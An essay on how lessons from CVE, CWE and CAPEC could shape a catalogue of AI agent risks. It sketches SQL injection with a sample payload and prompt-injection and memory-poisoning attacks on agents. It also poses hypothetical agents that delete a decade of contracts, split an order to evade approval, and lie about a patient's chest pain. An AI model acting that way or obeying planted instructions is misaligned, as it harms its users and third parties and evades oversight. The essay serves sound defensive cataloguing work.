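# What a shared catalogue of AI agent risks can learn from CVE, CWE and CAPEC

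## What CVE, CWE and CAPEC list, and what an agent catalogue would list

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) are public lists used in computer security. CVE lists specific flaws in specific products, CWE lists the recurring types of mistake behind such flaws, and CAPEC lists recurring ways of attacking them. Each item has one agreed identifier and one description, so a software maker, a competitor and a government agency can be sure they are talking about the same thing. CVE, the oldest, dates from 1999. Anyone who wants a similar list for AI agents, the systems that book, buy, write code or send messages on somebody's behalf, can learn from 27 years of decisions, including some bad ones.

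### One flaw in three lists

The company Progress sells MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange files. In May and June 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in its web application that could give someone without an account access to its database. Depending on the type of database, the intruder might work out its structure and contents, and alter or delete parts of it. On 2 June MITRE, the American non-profit that operates CVE, CWE and CAPEC, published a record of the flaw as CVE-2023-34362. GCVE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), a copy of that record on a European vulnerability database, contains MITRE's original text and what other bodies later added.

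MITRE's one-paragraph text in the MOVEit record identifies the product, the kind of flaw and the five releases that fixed it, and notes that all older versions have the flaw. An administrator can compare a version number with it and know whether to update. Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, a security company's guide, describes CVE as the global standard for identifying and cataloguing publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The MOVEit record is typical in that it describes a flaw in a product that somebody can exploit and the maker can remove.

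The rest of the record was nearly empty when MITRE released it. The fields for vendor, product, version and type of weakness all contained "n/a", although the paragraph of text covered all four. Two American government bodies then added the missing data, work that security people call enrichment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which usually takes in new CVE records within an hour and then adds the weakness type, the affected products in machine-readable form and a severity score. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds similar data of its own.

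The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The MOVEit flaw scored 9.8 because the attack works over a network, is not complicated, needs no account or user action, and can seriously damage the data's secrecy, integrity and availability.

Enrichment doesn't always make a record consistent, though, even for one of the most closely watched flaws of its year. In MITRE's text, the first fixed release in the 2021.0 line is 2021.0.6. The fields that CISA filled in and the version list in NVD's *CVE-2023-34362* have the flaw ending at 2021.0.7, and the other four release lines are off by one in the same way. An administrator running 2021.0.6 would therefore find that release listed as fixed in the text but vulnerable in the structured data.

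Both NVD and CISA assigned the flaw to CWE-89. In MITRE's *CWE-89*, the mistake is to build a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases, out of text from outside, without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. One of MITRE's examples is a program that looks up a user's items by name. It pastes whatever the user types between two quotation marks and sends the result to the database. An attacker with the user name wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`, and the database receives this:

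`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a';`

The apostrophe after "name" closes the quotation early, so the rest of what the attacker typed becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the attacker gets everybody's items. The standard remedy is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can't become part of the command. The same mistake can occur in any program that uses a database, not just MOVEit, and the remedy is the same, so it is listed once as a type instead of being explained again in thousands of CVE records.

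Most people call this mistake "SQL injection", which was also the name of its CWE entry until April 2008. The current name is the clumsier "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", with "SQL Injection" in brackets after it. MITRE now classes "SQL injection" as an attack-oriented term because it describes what the adversary does rather than what the programmer did, which is the subject of CWE.

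The third list, CAPEC, describes what attackers do. Its entry for SQL injection, MITRE's *CAPEC-66*, sets out the attack as a procedure. The attacker first surveys the application to see what it offers, then enters quotation marks, hyphens and similar characters into each field until one of them breaks a query. The attacker guesses what that query looks like, adds to it bit by bit, and finally uses the refined query to read, change or delete data. MITRE rates the skill needed as low. The entry also lists the attack's prerequisites, its likely consequences and signs a defender might notice, such as a burst of malformed queries.

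It helps to list the mistake and the attack separately, even though they share a name and nearly always occur together, because different people need them. A programmer needs to know how to write the query properly, while a tester who has no access to the code needs to know what to type. The same attack can also work against many products, which a list of product flaws does not show. In 2008, according to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs.

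The MOVEit record contains no CAPEC number and connects to CAPEC only through CWE-89. The record includes CWE-89 only because NVD and CISA added it, and CISA did so in June 2024, a year after the attacks. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*, a machine-readable copy of the CWE-89 entry, lists six related attack patterns. These are CAPEC-66 and five narrower patterns that belong under it, such as blind SQL injection and running operating-system commands through the database. So "MOVEit was a case of CAPEC-66" is a sound inference from the weakness type, but nobody recorded it as a fact about the attack, and the record doesn't show which of the five narrower patterns the attackers used, if any.

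That looseness is partly deliberate. MITRE's *New to CAPEC?* describes an attack pattern as typically a method of using a weakness. MITRE warns there that CAPEC and CWE entries do not match one to one, because a pattern may need several weaknesses together or any one of several. MITRE also keeps consequences out of CAPEC. CAPEC has no entry for "denial of service" (flooding or crashing a system so that nobody can use it), because many different attacks can cause that result.

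Some CAPEC attack patterns have no matching weakness in CWE. In early 2023 MITRE reviewed the patterns that lacked a link to CWE, added 58 links, and wrote explanations for the patterns that still had none. MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) gives the example of social engineering, in which the attacker deceives a person. CWE does not cover it in the way CAPEC presents it. When an employee reads out a password to a convincing caller, the attack does not depend on a bug in a program. This matters for agents because people can talk them into things too.

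### Who runs the lists, and how big they are

Two MITRE researchers, David Mann and Steven Christey, proposed CVE at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999, so that databases using different names for the same flaw could share one. The public list opened that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. It now has more than 308,000, of which 48,185 were added in 2025, according to Vectra AI. MITRE, CISA and a board run the programme together, although CISA claims the mandate to lead it. MITRE no longer writes most records. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reported in May that more than 500 organisations, many of them software makers, can assign CVE numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs).

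CWE began with faults that people had found in real code. In a project called PLOVER, MITRE abstracted these faults and grouped them into classes. A wider community then settled definitions under a NIST project, and the first CWE list came out in 2006. Version 5.0, dated 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The other entries include groupings and views that arrange the weaknesses for different readers. Christey, who helped to propose CVE in 1999, is still CWE's technical lead.

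CAPEC, the youngest of the three, started in 2007 and has fared worst. MITRE has listed no newer version since *CAPEC List Version 3.9*, which came out in January 2023 and has 559 attack patterns.

### Where agents differ

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, with some freedom over the steps. The software around the AI model has the flaws of ordinary software, which the existing lists already cover. For example, MITRE's real cases for CWE-89 include an SQL injection in an AI chatbot, which an attacker could carry out through a message in the conversation. In April 2026 MITRE added a view to CWE that groups existing entries for weaknesses common in AI products. That release added no new weaknesses. A later release, version 5.0, lets editors mark the phase of an AI system's development in which a weakness arises.

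An agent catalogue has little reason to copy any of that. It would add two kinds of harm that come from the agent's behaviour, misbehaviour and misuse. Misbehaviour is when an agent acts against the intent of its user or operator without an adversary causing it. Misuse is when a person uses an agent to cause harm, or turns someone else's agent to harmful ends. For example, a fraudster might have his own agent write to a thousand pensioners, or someone might hide an instruction in a web page, knowing that a visitor's agent will read the page and send off the visitor's files.

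The agent failure most like the SQL injection flaw in MOVEit is the hidden instruction. In both, an attacker supplies text that the system ends up treating as a command. A CAPEC-style entry could easily describe the attack step by step, but the hidden instruction is harder to prevent. A database can receive commands and data through separate channels, while a language model reads its instructions and a web page as one run of text. Developers can label the page as untrusted and train the model to ignore orders in it. This helps, but it does not guarantee, as separate channels do, that data won't be treated as a command.

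Agent misbehaviour is further from what CVE, CWE and CAPEC list. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free some space on a shared drive by noon, and the agent deletes the largest folder, which contains ten years of signed contracts. This can happen without a defect in the code. The delete command deleted what the agent selected, and the access controls let through an account that had permission to delete files. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, and a security engineer may call the permission the flaw, since MITRE's advice for CWE-89 and many other weaknesses is to run code with the lowest privileges it needs. But the agent needed to delete files to do its job, and no access-control setting separates the files the manager would have been glad to lose from the ones she wanted to keep.

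Another example is a purchasing agent that needs a manager's approval for any order above £500. Faced with a £900 order, it sometimes places two orders of £450, say in one run out of forty. The developer rewords the instructions and later retrains the model, and the rate falls to one in five hundred. A new model, released for other reasons, brings it back up to one in a hundred. Unlike the flaw in MOVEit, this one has no patch that removes it. The firm could, and probably should, have its payment system add up orders to the same supplier, but that would close the gap only in its own purchasing. The same model would be as likely as before to get round a different rule at another firm.

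The last case has no attacker. A patient asks an agent for the earliest appointment it can get at a clinic. The agent writes to the receptionist, falsely claiming that the patient has chest pain, and gets a slot that afternoon. Another patient now waits longer. No one planted an instruction or asked the agent to lie. CAPEC-66 starts with an adversary who surveys the target, but no one here fits that role, since the patient wanted an appointment and the clinic's booking system worked as it should.

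These cases are all ordinary, and someone who runs agents would want to look each of them up, see whether others have met it and learn what they did about it. CVE, CWE and CAPEC provide much the same service for software. But all three schemes developed around flaws that a programmer can fix and adversaries who look for them, and so did their rules for counting, naming and describing entries. Which of those rules still work when the defect, the patch or the attacker is missing, and what must replace the ones that don't?

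## Choosing the kind of thing to list

The first decision is what kind of thing an entry describes. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a web page, and a solicitor's AI agent reads the page and emails a client's file to a stranger. A catalogue could record this as a weakness (the agent can't reliably tell instructions it should follow from other text it reads), an attack (planting an instruction where an agent will read it), a behaviour (sending a private file to someone the user never named), a harm (a breach of confidentiality) or an event, with a date and the name of the firm.

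The choice determines which cases are grouped together. A list of harms would group the solicitor's agent with mistyped addresses and stolen laptops, which need quite different remedies. A list of attacks would group it with planted instructions that made an agent buy or delete something. A list of behaviours might group it with an agent that sent the file because it misunderstood its user, with no attacker involved.

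### Why CWE and CAPEC keep mistakes and attacks apart

A CAPEC entry is a form with fixed fields. The prerequisites field lists what must be true of the target for the attack to work. For SQL injection, the target must use SQL queries and put user input into them without checking it properly. The execution flow describes the attacker's steps in three phases, exploring, experimenting and exploiting, with techniques for each step. The related weaknesses field lists CWE numbers. Other fields cover the skill and resources the attacker needs, signs a defender could notice, consequences, mitigations and examples.

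CWE entries have fields for the stage of development at which a mistake is introduced, ways to detect it and ways to prevent it, but they have no execution flow.

Keeping separate lists suits programmers and testers, who need different things, and also saves work. Suppose there are five ways to attack a web form, and each can exploit any of four coding mistakes. Two lists need nine entries, plus the links between them. A single list with an entry for every combination of attack and mistake needs twenty, and each new attack adds four more. The editors would also have to keep the remedy for each mistake up to date in five places.

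CWE has separate entries for mistakes that lead to one another. For example, a program may calculate a number too large for the space reserved for it, set aside too little memory as a result, and then write past the end of that memory. MITRE calls the calculation error "primary" and the write past the end "resultant". The solicitor's agent had a similar pair of problems. It followed an instruction from a web page, and it could send email to any address without asking. Fixing either problem would have stopped the file from leaving the office.

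CAPEC's form suits the hidden instruction well. The prerequisites are that the agent reads something the attacker can write to and that it can send data out. The attacker finds out which pages the agent visits, tries different wordings on a copy of the agent, plants the best one and waits.

The same form does not fit the office agent that deleted ten years of contracts to free some disk space. An editor could fill in the consequences and probably the prerequisites, but there was no attacker to explore, experiment or exploit, so the execution flow would be blank and the field for the attacker's skill would not apply. A catalogue that adopts CAPEC's format unchanged will therefore leave out misbehaviour, whether or not its editors intend it.

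### What CWE has for AI

CWE looks more promising, since a weakness can be described without an attacker. MITRE's AI view, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448), was released in April 2026 and contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Thirteen of them were already familiar from ordinary software, such as command injection and missing checks on whether a user may do something.

The other four are specific to AI, according to MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

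- **CWE-1039**: a system that recognises images, sounds or other complex data doesn't cope with inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- **CWE-1426**: a product uses generative AI but doesn't properly check that the output fits its security, content or privacy policy.
- **CWE-1427**: a product builds prompts out of outside data in such a way that the language model can't tell the user's input from the developer's directions.
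- **CWE-1434**: a product runs its model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

The collection has grown slowly. MITRE announced CWE-1427 in November 2024 (MITRE, 2024) and CWE-1434 ten months later (MITRE, 2025). MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes a CWE working group whose job is to find and fill such gaps.

MITRE's editors had trouble sorting even four entries. Three of them also appear in *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, a MITRE group for weaknesses that are frequent in products without any AI. A flaw in how a program builds prompts for a language model, for example, seems unlikely in a product that doesn't use one. Perhaps the editors wanted readers to find these entries in either group, but the overlap will puzzle an analyst who relies on the general group's definition.

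CWE-1427 shows what the weakness approach does well. Most people would call it "prompt injection". MITRE records that name as an alternative but labels it attack-oriented, because someone can tamper with a prompt through other weaknesses too. MITRE (2026) tried out a formal label for such names, "Attack-Focused", in test data for the new version of CWE. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 19 vulnerability records in which analysts cite the entry, including one for an October 2026 flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code. The flaw let a logged-in user insert content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make it run commands. GitLab fixed it in particular releases, as Progress did with MOVEit.

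CWE-1426 has the opposite problem, because it covers too many different incidents. The agent that deleted the contracts, the one that split a £900 order to avoid an approval rule and the one that invented chest pain to get an appointment all produced output that nobody checked properly. An analyst could correctly assign all three to CWE-1426. An operator who wants to know whether other agents have split orders would learn almost nothing from that number.

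"Excessive agency" is less clear-cut. The phrase comes from the security non-profit OWASP. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it is third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. CWE's AI view lists it as another name for CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which covers products that do something with more privileges than they need.

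That covers only part of what OWASP means. Its 2025 edition divided excessive agency into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The office agent needed every permission it had, but it had too much autonomy because it could remove a decade of contracts without first showing anyone a list. An analyst who looks for an unnecessary privilege won't find one and may conclude that nothing was wrong.

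MITRE says in a research-gap note in the AI view that, as of version 4.20, it is still hard to tell common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, a problem the working group has discussed many times. According to the note, much of the recent research concentrates on attacks or on how AI systems work, and research on weaknesses is at an early stage. Many public reports of AI vulnerabilities also turn out to concern ordinary software weaknesses.

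CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, did little to change this. MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 shows that none of the 16 new weaknesses joined the AI-specific group. The comparison does record a change in the general group's relationships, so a new weakness that AI products share with other software may have been added there.

The research-gap note also discusses the line between instructions and data, which AI researchers worry about a great deal. MITRE thinks the line matters less for CWE, because CWE mostly describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether the behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data behind a model. If that is right, an agent catalogue could take the same approach, and its editors could describe what an agent does wrong without first finding a faulty line of code, which usually doesn't exist for a language model.

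### The existing agent lists, entry by entry

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), a security company's digest, describes the first six entries in one line each, and they are of several different kinds. "Agent goal hijack" is an attack that changes what the agent is trying to achieve. "Tool misuse and exploitation" is a behaviour, although in Tenable's description somebody tricks the agent into it. "Identity and privilege abuse" covers both stolen and badly managed credentials, so it combines an attack and a weakness. "Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" refers to where the problem enters, "unexpected code execution" is an effect, and "memory and context poisoning" is an attack on one part of the agent.

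The remaining four are just as mixed: insecure communication between agents (a weakness), cascading failures (an effect), exploitation of people's trust in agents (an attack) and rogue agents (a behaviour).

Suppose an attacker publishes a free add-on for coding agents and hides nothing but puts an instruction in its description. An agent reads the description, saves the instruction in its memory and runs the attacker's program a week later. This case fits five of the ten entries: supply chain problems, memory poisoning, goal hijacking, tool misuse and unexpected code execution. If one company counts it as a supply chain problem and another as code execution, both are right, but nobody can compare their totals.

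Hardly any category fits the split order. "Tool misuse" fits by name, but it involves tricking the agent, and nobody tricked the purchasing agent. "Rogue agents" is perhaps closer, but the term is strong for an agent that follows the rule 39 times out of 40.

The list still serves OWASP's purpose, which is to draw attention to ten things worth worrying about. A security manager with an hour to brief the staff is better off with ten memorable headings than with a consistent scheme of two hundred. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications is mixed in the same way, with an attack (prompt injection) first and an effect (disclosure of sensitive information) second. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) also mixes different kinds of thing, counting collusion between agents, cascading failures, evasion of oversight and memory poisoning together as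 systemic risks.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems, is much more consistent. It arranges attacks by tactic (what the adversary wants at a given stage) and technique (how the adversary gets it), and illustrates them with case studies. Its techniques for agents include poisoning an agent's context and smuggling data out through the agent's own tools. However, it still lists a few effects as techniques, such as "External Harms".

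ATLAS's consistency limits its scope. When a coding agent recommends a software package that doesn't exist, it has made an ordinary error, and ATLAS has no entry for the error itself. It does have an entry for the attack in which an adversary notices which package names models tend to invent and publishes a malicious package under one of them. A catalogue of misbehaviour would need an entry for the original error even if no one exploited it.

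Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find problems, chose the broader approach in its 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems. The taxonomy sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new or already known from other AI systems. It clearly covers misbehaviour, since it has entries for "hallucinations" and for "misinterpretation of instructions", which would fit the deleted contracts. But it also counts agent injection (an attack), insufficient isolation (a weakness) and organisational knowledge loss (a harm that may take years to appear) as failure modes, so its entries overlap much as OWASP's do.

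In the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open project, a report describes one piece of evidence that a system fails, and a vulnerability entry describes the broader failure. A failure can qualify without an attacker, as a biased hiring model does. AVID classifies each failure by whether it concerns security, ethics or performance, and by the stage of development at which it arises. These labels are too coarse for agents. The ethics label, for example, covers a false claim of chest pain and nearly any other objectionable behaviour.

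| List | What an entry describes | Does it admit failures without an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPEC | An attack pattern | No |
| CWE's AI view | A weakness in a product | Yes, if a flaw in the product allowed them |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | An attack, weakness, location, effect or behaviour | In a few entries |
| MITRE ATLAS | An adversary's technique, with a few effects | Only as something an adversary can use |
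| Microsoft's taxonomy | A failure mode, which may be an attack, weakness, behaviour or harm | Yes |
| AVID | One observed failure, or the general problem behind it | Yes |

Most lists that include agent misbehaviour mix different kinds of entry or use broad categories, and the most consistent lists of attacks exclude it. This may be a historical accident, since people who study attacks could copy CAPEC and similar lists, but nobody had a comparable model for misbehaviour such as an agent lying to a receptionist.

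### Coding each case on several dimensions

Editors can answer several separate questions about each case instead of looking for the one right heading. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) did this for attacks on agents. They screened 186 sources that had appeared by July 2026, kept 98 and extracted 284 attacks. They say that current terms mix up carriers (a prompt, a tool description), mechanisms (poisoning, hijacking) and effects (stolen data). OWASP's list has the same problem.

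The coders assign each attack to exactly one class, based on the mechanism that makes it work. They separately record which component the attack targets, what access the attacker needs, how the harmful content arrives, where it enters, what triggers it and which of the agent's abilities the attack abuses. They also record what the attacker wants, what damage follows, whether the influence persists or spreads, and how good the evidence is, so that readers can distinguish attacks in a laboratory from attacks in the wild.

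In one example, an attacker plants text in the collection of documents that an agent consults. The text has no effect until somebody asks a question that retrieves it, and then the agent departs from its task. The class is memory poisoning, the point of entry is the document collection, and the trigger is retrieval.

Separate fields for entry and activation let an editor count combinations that a single heading would hide. In 28 of the 284 attacks, outside content such as a web page takes effect as soon as the agent processes it. In ten, the harmful content is stored in memory and takes effect when the agent recalls it. A filter that examines only what the agent is currently reading might catch the first kind but miss the second, because the original page may be gone by the time the agent acts. As Truong-Le and colleagues point out, these counts reflect what researchers chose to write about,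 so they don't show which attacks happen most often.

One of the documented disagreements shows how the class rule works. Someone had trained a hidden trigger into a model, and when the trigger appeared, the agent misused a tool. One coder chose the class for tool attacks because the misuse was visible. The other chose the class for backdoors, and the adjudicator agreed, because the backdoor caused the misuse. Both coders would have had a good case under OWASP's headings.

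The eight classes are supposed to describe mechanisms, but some also depend on location. Truong-Le and colleagues classify a hidden instruction in a web page or a tool's output as prompt injection, but one in a tool's description as a tool attack, even though the agent mistakes text for an instruction in both cases. They also treat supply chains as a delivery channel, which should make them a separate dimension, yet one of the classes is "agent skills and supply-chain attacks", with 51 attacks.

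The evidence on consistency is encouraging but incomplete. Before any adjudication, two coders working separately chose the same class for 79% of the 159 attacks that both had identified and classified. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They did much worse on some other fields, such as which component a safeguard protects, where they agreed 41% of the time. The published agreement figures don't cover entry point, activation or the other attack dimensions, so this work doesn't show whether those fields are easy to apply, and more fields give coders more chances to disagree.

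For an agent catalogue the larger problem is scope. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors, and two of their fields, the attacker's access and the attacker's objective, assume that there is an attacker. The repair is fairly simple. Replace those two with a field for who wanted the harm, and allow "nobody" as an answer. The cases from the opening section, together with the solicitor's agent, might then look like this:

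| Case | Who wanted the harm? | Where did the cause come in? | What did the agent do? | What could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's file sent to a stranger | An outsider | A web page | Sent private data to someone its user hadn't named | Approval for new recipients |
| Letters to a thousand pensioners | The agent's own user | The user's request | Wrote fraudulent messages on request | A refusal, or monitoring by the provider |
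| Contracts deleted | Nobody | A vague request | Deleted files without checking that they were disposable | A list for the manager to approve |
| £900 order split in two | Nobody | Unknown | Got round an approval rule | Adding up orders to the same supplier |
| False claim of chest pain | Nobody | Unknown | Lied to a third party to help its user | Unknown |

The second column separates misuse from misbehaviour, and the fourth is the only one that an editor can fill in with some confidence for every case. An editor can tell from the clinic's messages that the agent lied, but not why. The training may have rewarded getting results too strongly, or a phrase in the patient's request may have suggested urgency. A programmer can find the query behind a SQL injection by reading the code, but a language model's developer may have several explanations and no way to choose between them for months.

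### One mixed list or several linked ones

This is a good reason for an agent catalogue to list behaviours. An entry might be "splits an action into smaller ones to get round an approval rule". Someone who has only the agent's log can recognise this behaviour, and the entry applies whether or not the agent was attacked. Harms and locations would be fields, and events would be instance records that point to a behaviour.

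A serious objection to listing behaviours is that they are symptoms, and the same symptom can have different causes. An agent may send a private file to a stranger because of a planted instruction, a misread request or an outdated address book, and each needs a different remedy. CWE moved away from names like "SQL injection" for much the same reason, so that its entries would describe what the programmer can fix rather than what people see.

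The objection is right about remedies, but the cause should still be a separate field rather than the entry itself. The reporter can leave that field empty, and an investigator can fill it in later. The behaviour entry then stays the same when someone works out the cause, and the file-sending cases can have three different explanations without being renumbered. If the cause were the entry, a reporter who didn't know it would have to guess or wait.

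The remaining question is whether causes and attacks should have their own lists, as in CWE and CAPEC, or stay as text inside each entry. A mixed list fits on a page, gives each case one number, and is simple enough for a newcomer to use after a short talk. With separate lists, the reporter has to find two or three numbers and understand why they differ.

A detailed list can still be reduced to a simple one. MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends* is a view of CWE that puts every weakness into exactly one category. MITRE admits that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic" and calls the result "forced bucketing", but keeps the view because it makes some kinds of analysis simpler. The simplification does little harm because the full hierarchy still exists elsewhere. But missing detail can't be recovered from a simple list. For example,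 a tally of cases under "tool misuse" doesn't show which of them involved an attacker.

Links also make it possible to check which safeguards work against which attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 452 safeguards separately from the attacks and linked a safeguard to an attack only where a source explicitly connected the two, which produced 660 links. Researchers had tested the safeguard against that particular attack in 278 of them, and Truong-Le and colleagues judged the protection strong in only 32. If the advice were instead written into each attack's description as a paragraph on mitigation, the 382 untested pairings would be very hard to spot.

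But someone has to add and maintain every link. The MOVEit record has no CAPEC number, and because CAPEC is not being updated, any scheme that depends on it for new kinds of attack may never get the entries it needs. A new catalogue with only a few editors could easily end up with three half-empty lists that link to one another.

It seems wiser to start with one list of behaviours, with separate fields in each entry for the attack, the suspected cause and the missing control. Once editors are describing the same planted web page in a dozen entries, they can move the description to a separate list of attacks and link to it from each entry. A top ten for newcomers can mix attacks, effects and behaviours, as OWASP's does, as long as it is only a view of the catalogue and nobody uses its headings to classify cases.

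## Deciding what counts as one entry

Before Steven Christey helped propose CVE in 1999, he was shopping for a program that scans computers for known vulnerabilities. One vendor claimed 400 checks for its tool and another claimed 200, but the two tools covered about the same number of distinct problems. Christey told GCN (2009), a government technology magazine, that the tools counted vulnerabilities differently, so he couldn't tell how many each one really tested for.

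Two honest counts of the same flaws can differ, because counting a flaw separately for every operating system it affects gives a bigger total than counting it once. Two catalogues of agent failures could easily differ by a factor of two for the same reason. The problem matters most for instance records, the entries for particular flaws and events, because people add those up and compare the totals.

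### What CVE lets in

The organisations that assign CVE numbers (CNAs) follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect in August. A CNA first decides whether a report describes a vulnerability. The product must have a weakness that someone can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. It doesn't require a faulty line of code, so an agent that obeys a hidden instruction can qualify.

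Some of the more specific rules matter for agents:

- If a product's maker decides that the product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree.
- Insecure default settings should count, especially if they surprise users or let an attacker straight in. Well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not.
- Getting past a safeguard that is imperfect by nature, such as a detection filter, should not count, unless the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
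- A vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists.
- A CNA must not decide a case solely on the ground that the product uses AI.

A CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number, so people can at least discuss the issue. An agent catalogue should probably do the same, since its editors will meet many doubtful cases, and removing a doubtful entry is easier than noticing a missing one.

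### One flaw or several

The CNA then decides how many CVE numbers to assign. The main test is whether somebody could fix two flaws independently. If so, each gets its own CVE number. CWE has separate entries for a miscalculated value and the memory error that results from it, but a CNA should count such a pair as one vulnerability.

The CVE Program's draft *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed separating vulnerabilities by whether they can be fixed independently, a test that replaced the older one of separating them by type. Under the older test, two SQL injection flaws in different parts of one program could share a number, even though a programmer might fix one and miss the other.

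When several products have the same flaw, the number of entries depends on whether they share the vulnerable code. A flaw in an image library that fifty programs include gets one CVE number, which all fifty share. If fifty programmers make the same mistake separately, each program's flaw should get its own number. A further rule covers products that rely on another product's functions or on a published standard. If the standard can be used securely, each known program that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it can't, the flaw in the standard gets a single number.

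A CNA that isn't sure whether two flaws can be fixed independently should assign one number, but a CNA that isn't sure whether two products share code should assign two. A plausible reason is that a wrongly shared number is more harmful when it covers two products, because a customer may update one and believe the other is safe. When it covers two flaws in one product, the same maker still hears about both.

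### CVE's working group on AI

Since August 2024, a CVE working group has been trying to decide how these rules apply to AI, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, an article from a security company. The group surveyed people on when an AI flaw should get a CVE number, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to board minutes (CVE Program, 2025). In January 2025 the board agreed to draft a blog post on the group's findings and recommendations, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for 8 January (CVE Program, 2025).

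By autumn the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, its main point was that most of the problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Board members also wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

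Keller reports an early conclusion that a prompt injection generally shouldn't get a CVE number if the attacker merely gets past a detection filter, but can get one if it results in a familiar kind of security failure, such as exposure of personal data. For example, a user who gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address has probably found a CVE vulnerability, but one who only gets it to swear probably hasn't.

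CNAs do assign numbers to such flaws. A later copy of GCVE's list has 29 records that cite the prompt-injection weakness, CWE-1427, up from 19 in the copy described earlier. In one from November 2026, logged-in users could get a chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS to reveal its developer's hidden instructions.

NVIDIA takes a stricter view of models, arguing that CVE numbers are for exploitable flaws in software components and that most attacks on AI models exploit the way a model is expected to work. It makes a possible exception for a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger, because the altered model is a specific file that people can track.

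All of this concerns attacks. When the agent deleted ten years of contracts, nobody had injected anything, so the working group's distinction on prompt injection doesn't apply. The incident would also be hard to fit under a definition that requires something to exploit. Research on CVE's coverage of AI is limited in much the same way. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI", which leaves no obvious place for harm that nobody intended.

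### Where the counting rules strain

An agent catalogue must do more than delete the word "exploited" from CVE's tests, because they also assume that a flaw is either present or absent. The purchasing agent from the opening section split a £900 order in one run out of 40. A tester who runs it 40 times has a 36% chance, or (39/40)⁴⁰, of never seeing the problem. Once the developer has reduced the rate to one in 500, the tester has a 92% chance of missing it in 40 runs and needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

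CNAs need "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, but that standard doesn't specify how many runs of an agent are enough. A customer who saw a split order and a developer who couldn't reproduce it may both be honest. An entry should therefore give the number of failures, the number of runs and the settings, instead of a yes or no.

The rate also changes with the model. The purchasing agent's rate fell after retraining and rose again when a new model replaced the old one. CVE's rules let a CNA treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old number, so one CNA could make three entries from a history that another records as one. It seems better to keep a single entry and add a line for each model version. The entry should also give the date of each test, because a company that hosts an agent can replace the model without changing the product's version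 number.

Whether a case gets an entry may also depend on how the agent got its permissions. If the office agent could delete shared files by default and its maker had hardly documented this, CVE's rule on default settings might apply. If the manager had switched that permission on herself after reading a clear warning, the rule probably wouldn't apply, even though the agent and the deletion would be the same. In guidance for AI companies taking part in a 2026 pilot, the CVE Program advises against assigning a number when the exposed set-up is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance in practice. That advice keeps theoretical flaws out of a list of software vulnerabilities, but an agent catalogue that followed it strictly could lose many of its most useful cases. The catalogue should record permissions as a field in each entry and only rarely exclude a case because of them.

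Independent fixability is the hardest criterion to apply to AI agents. Suppose the same model runs the purchasing agent and the agent that lied to the clinic, and its developer can reduce both behaviours only by retraining it. No one knows beforehand whether retraining would fix one behaviour without fixing the other. When it is unclear whether two problems can be fixed independently, CVE assigns them a single number by default, so an editor who applied this rule literally could file nearly everything wrong with a model under one entry.

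*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent system can fail because of how its components interact, even when each one performs as expected. The vulnerability then belongs to the system as a whole, and there is no single part to fix.

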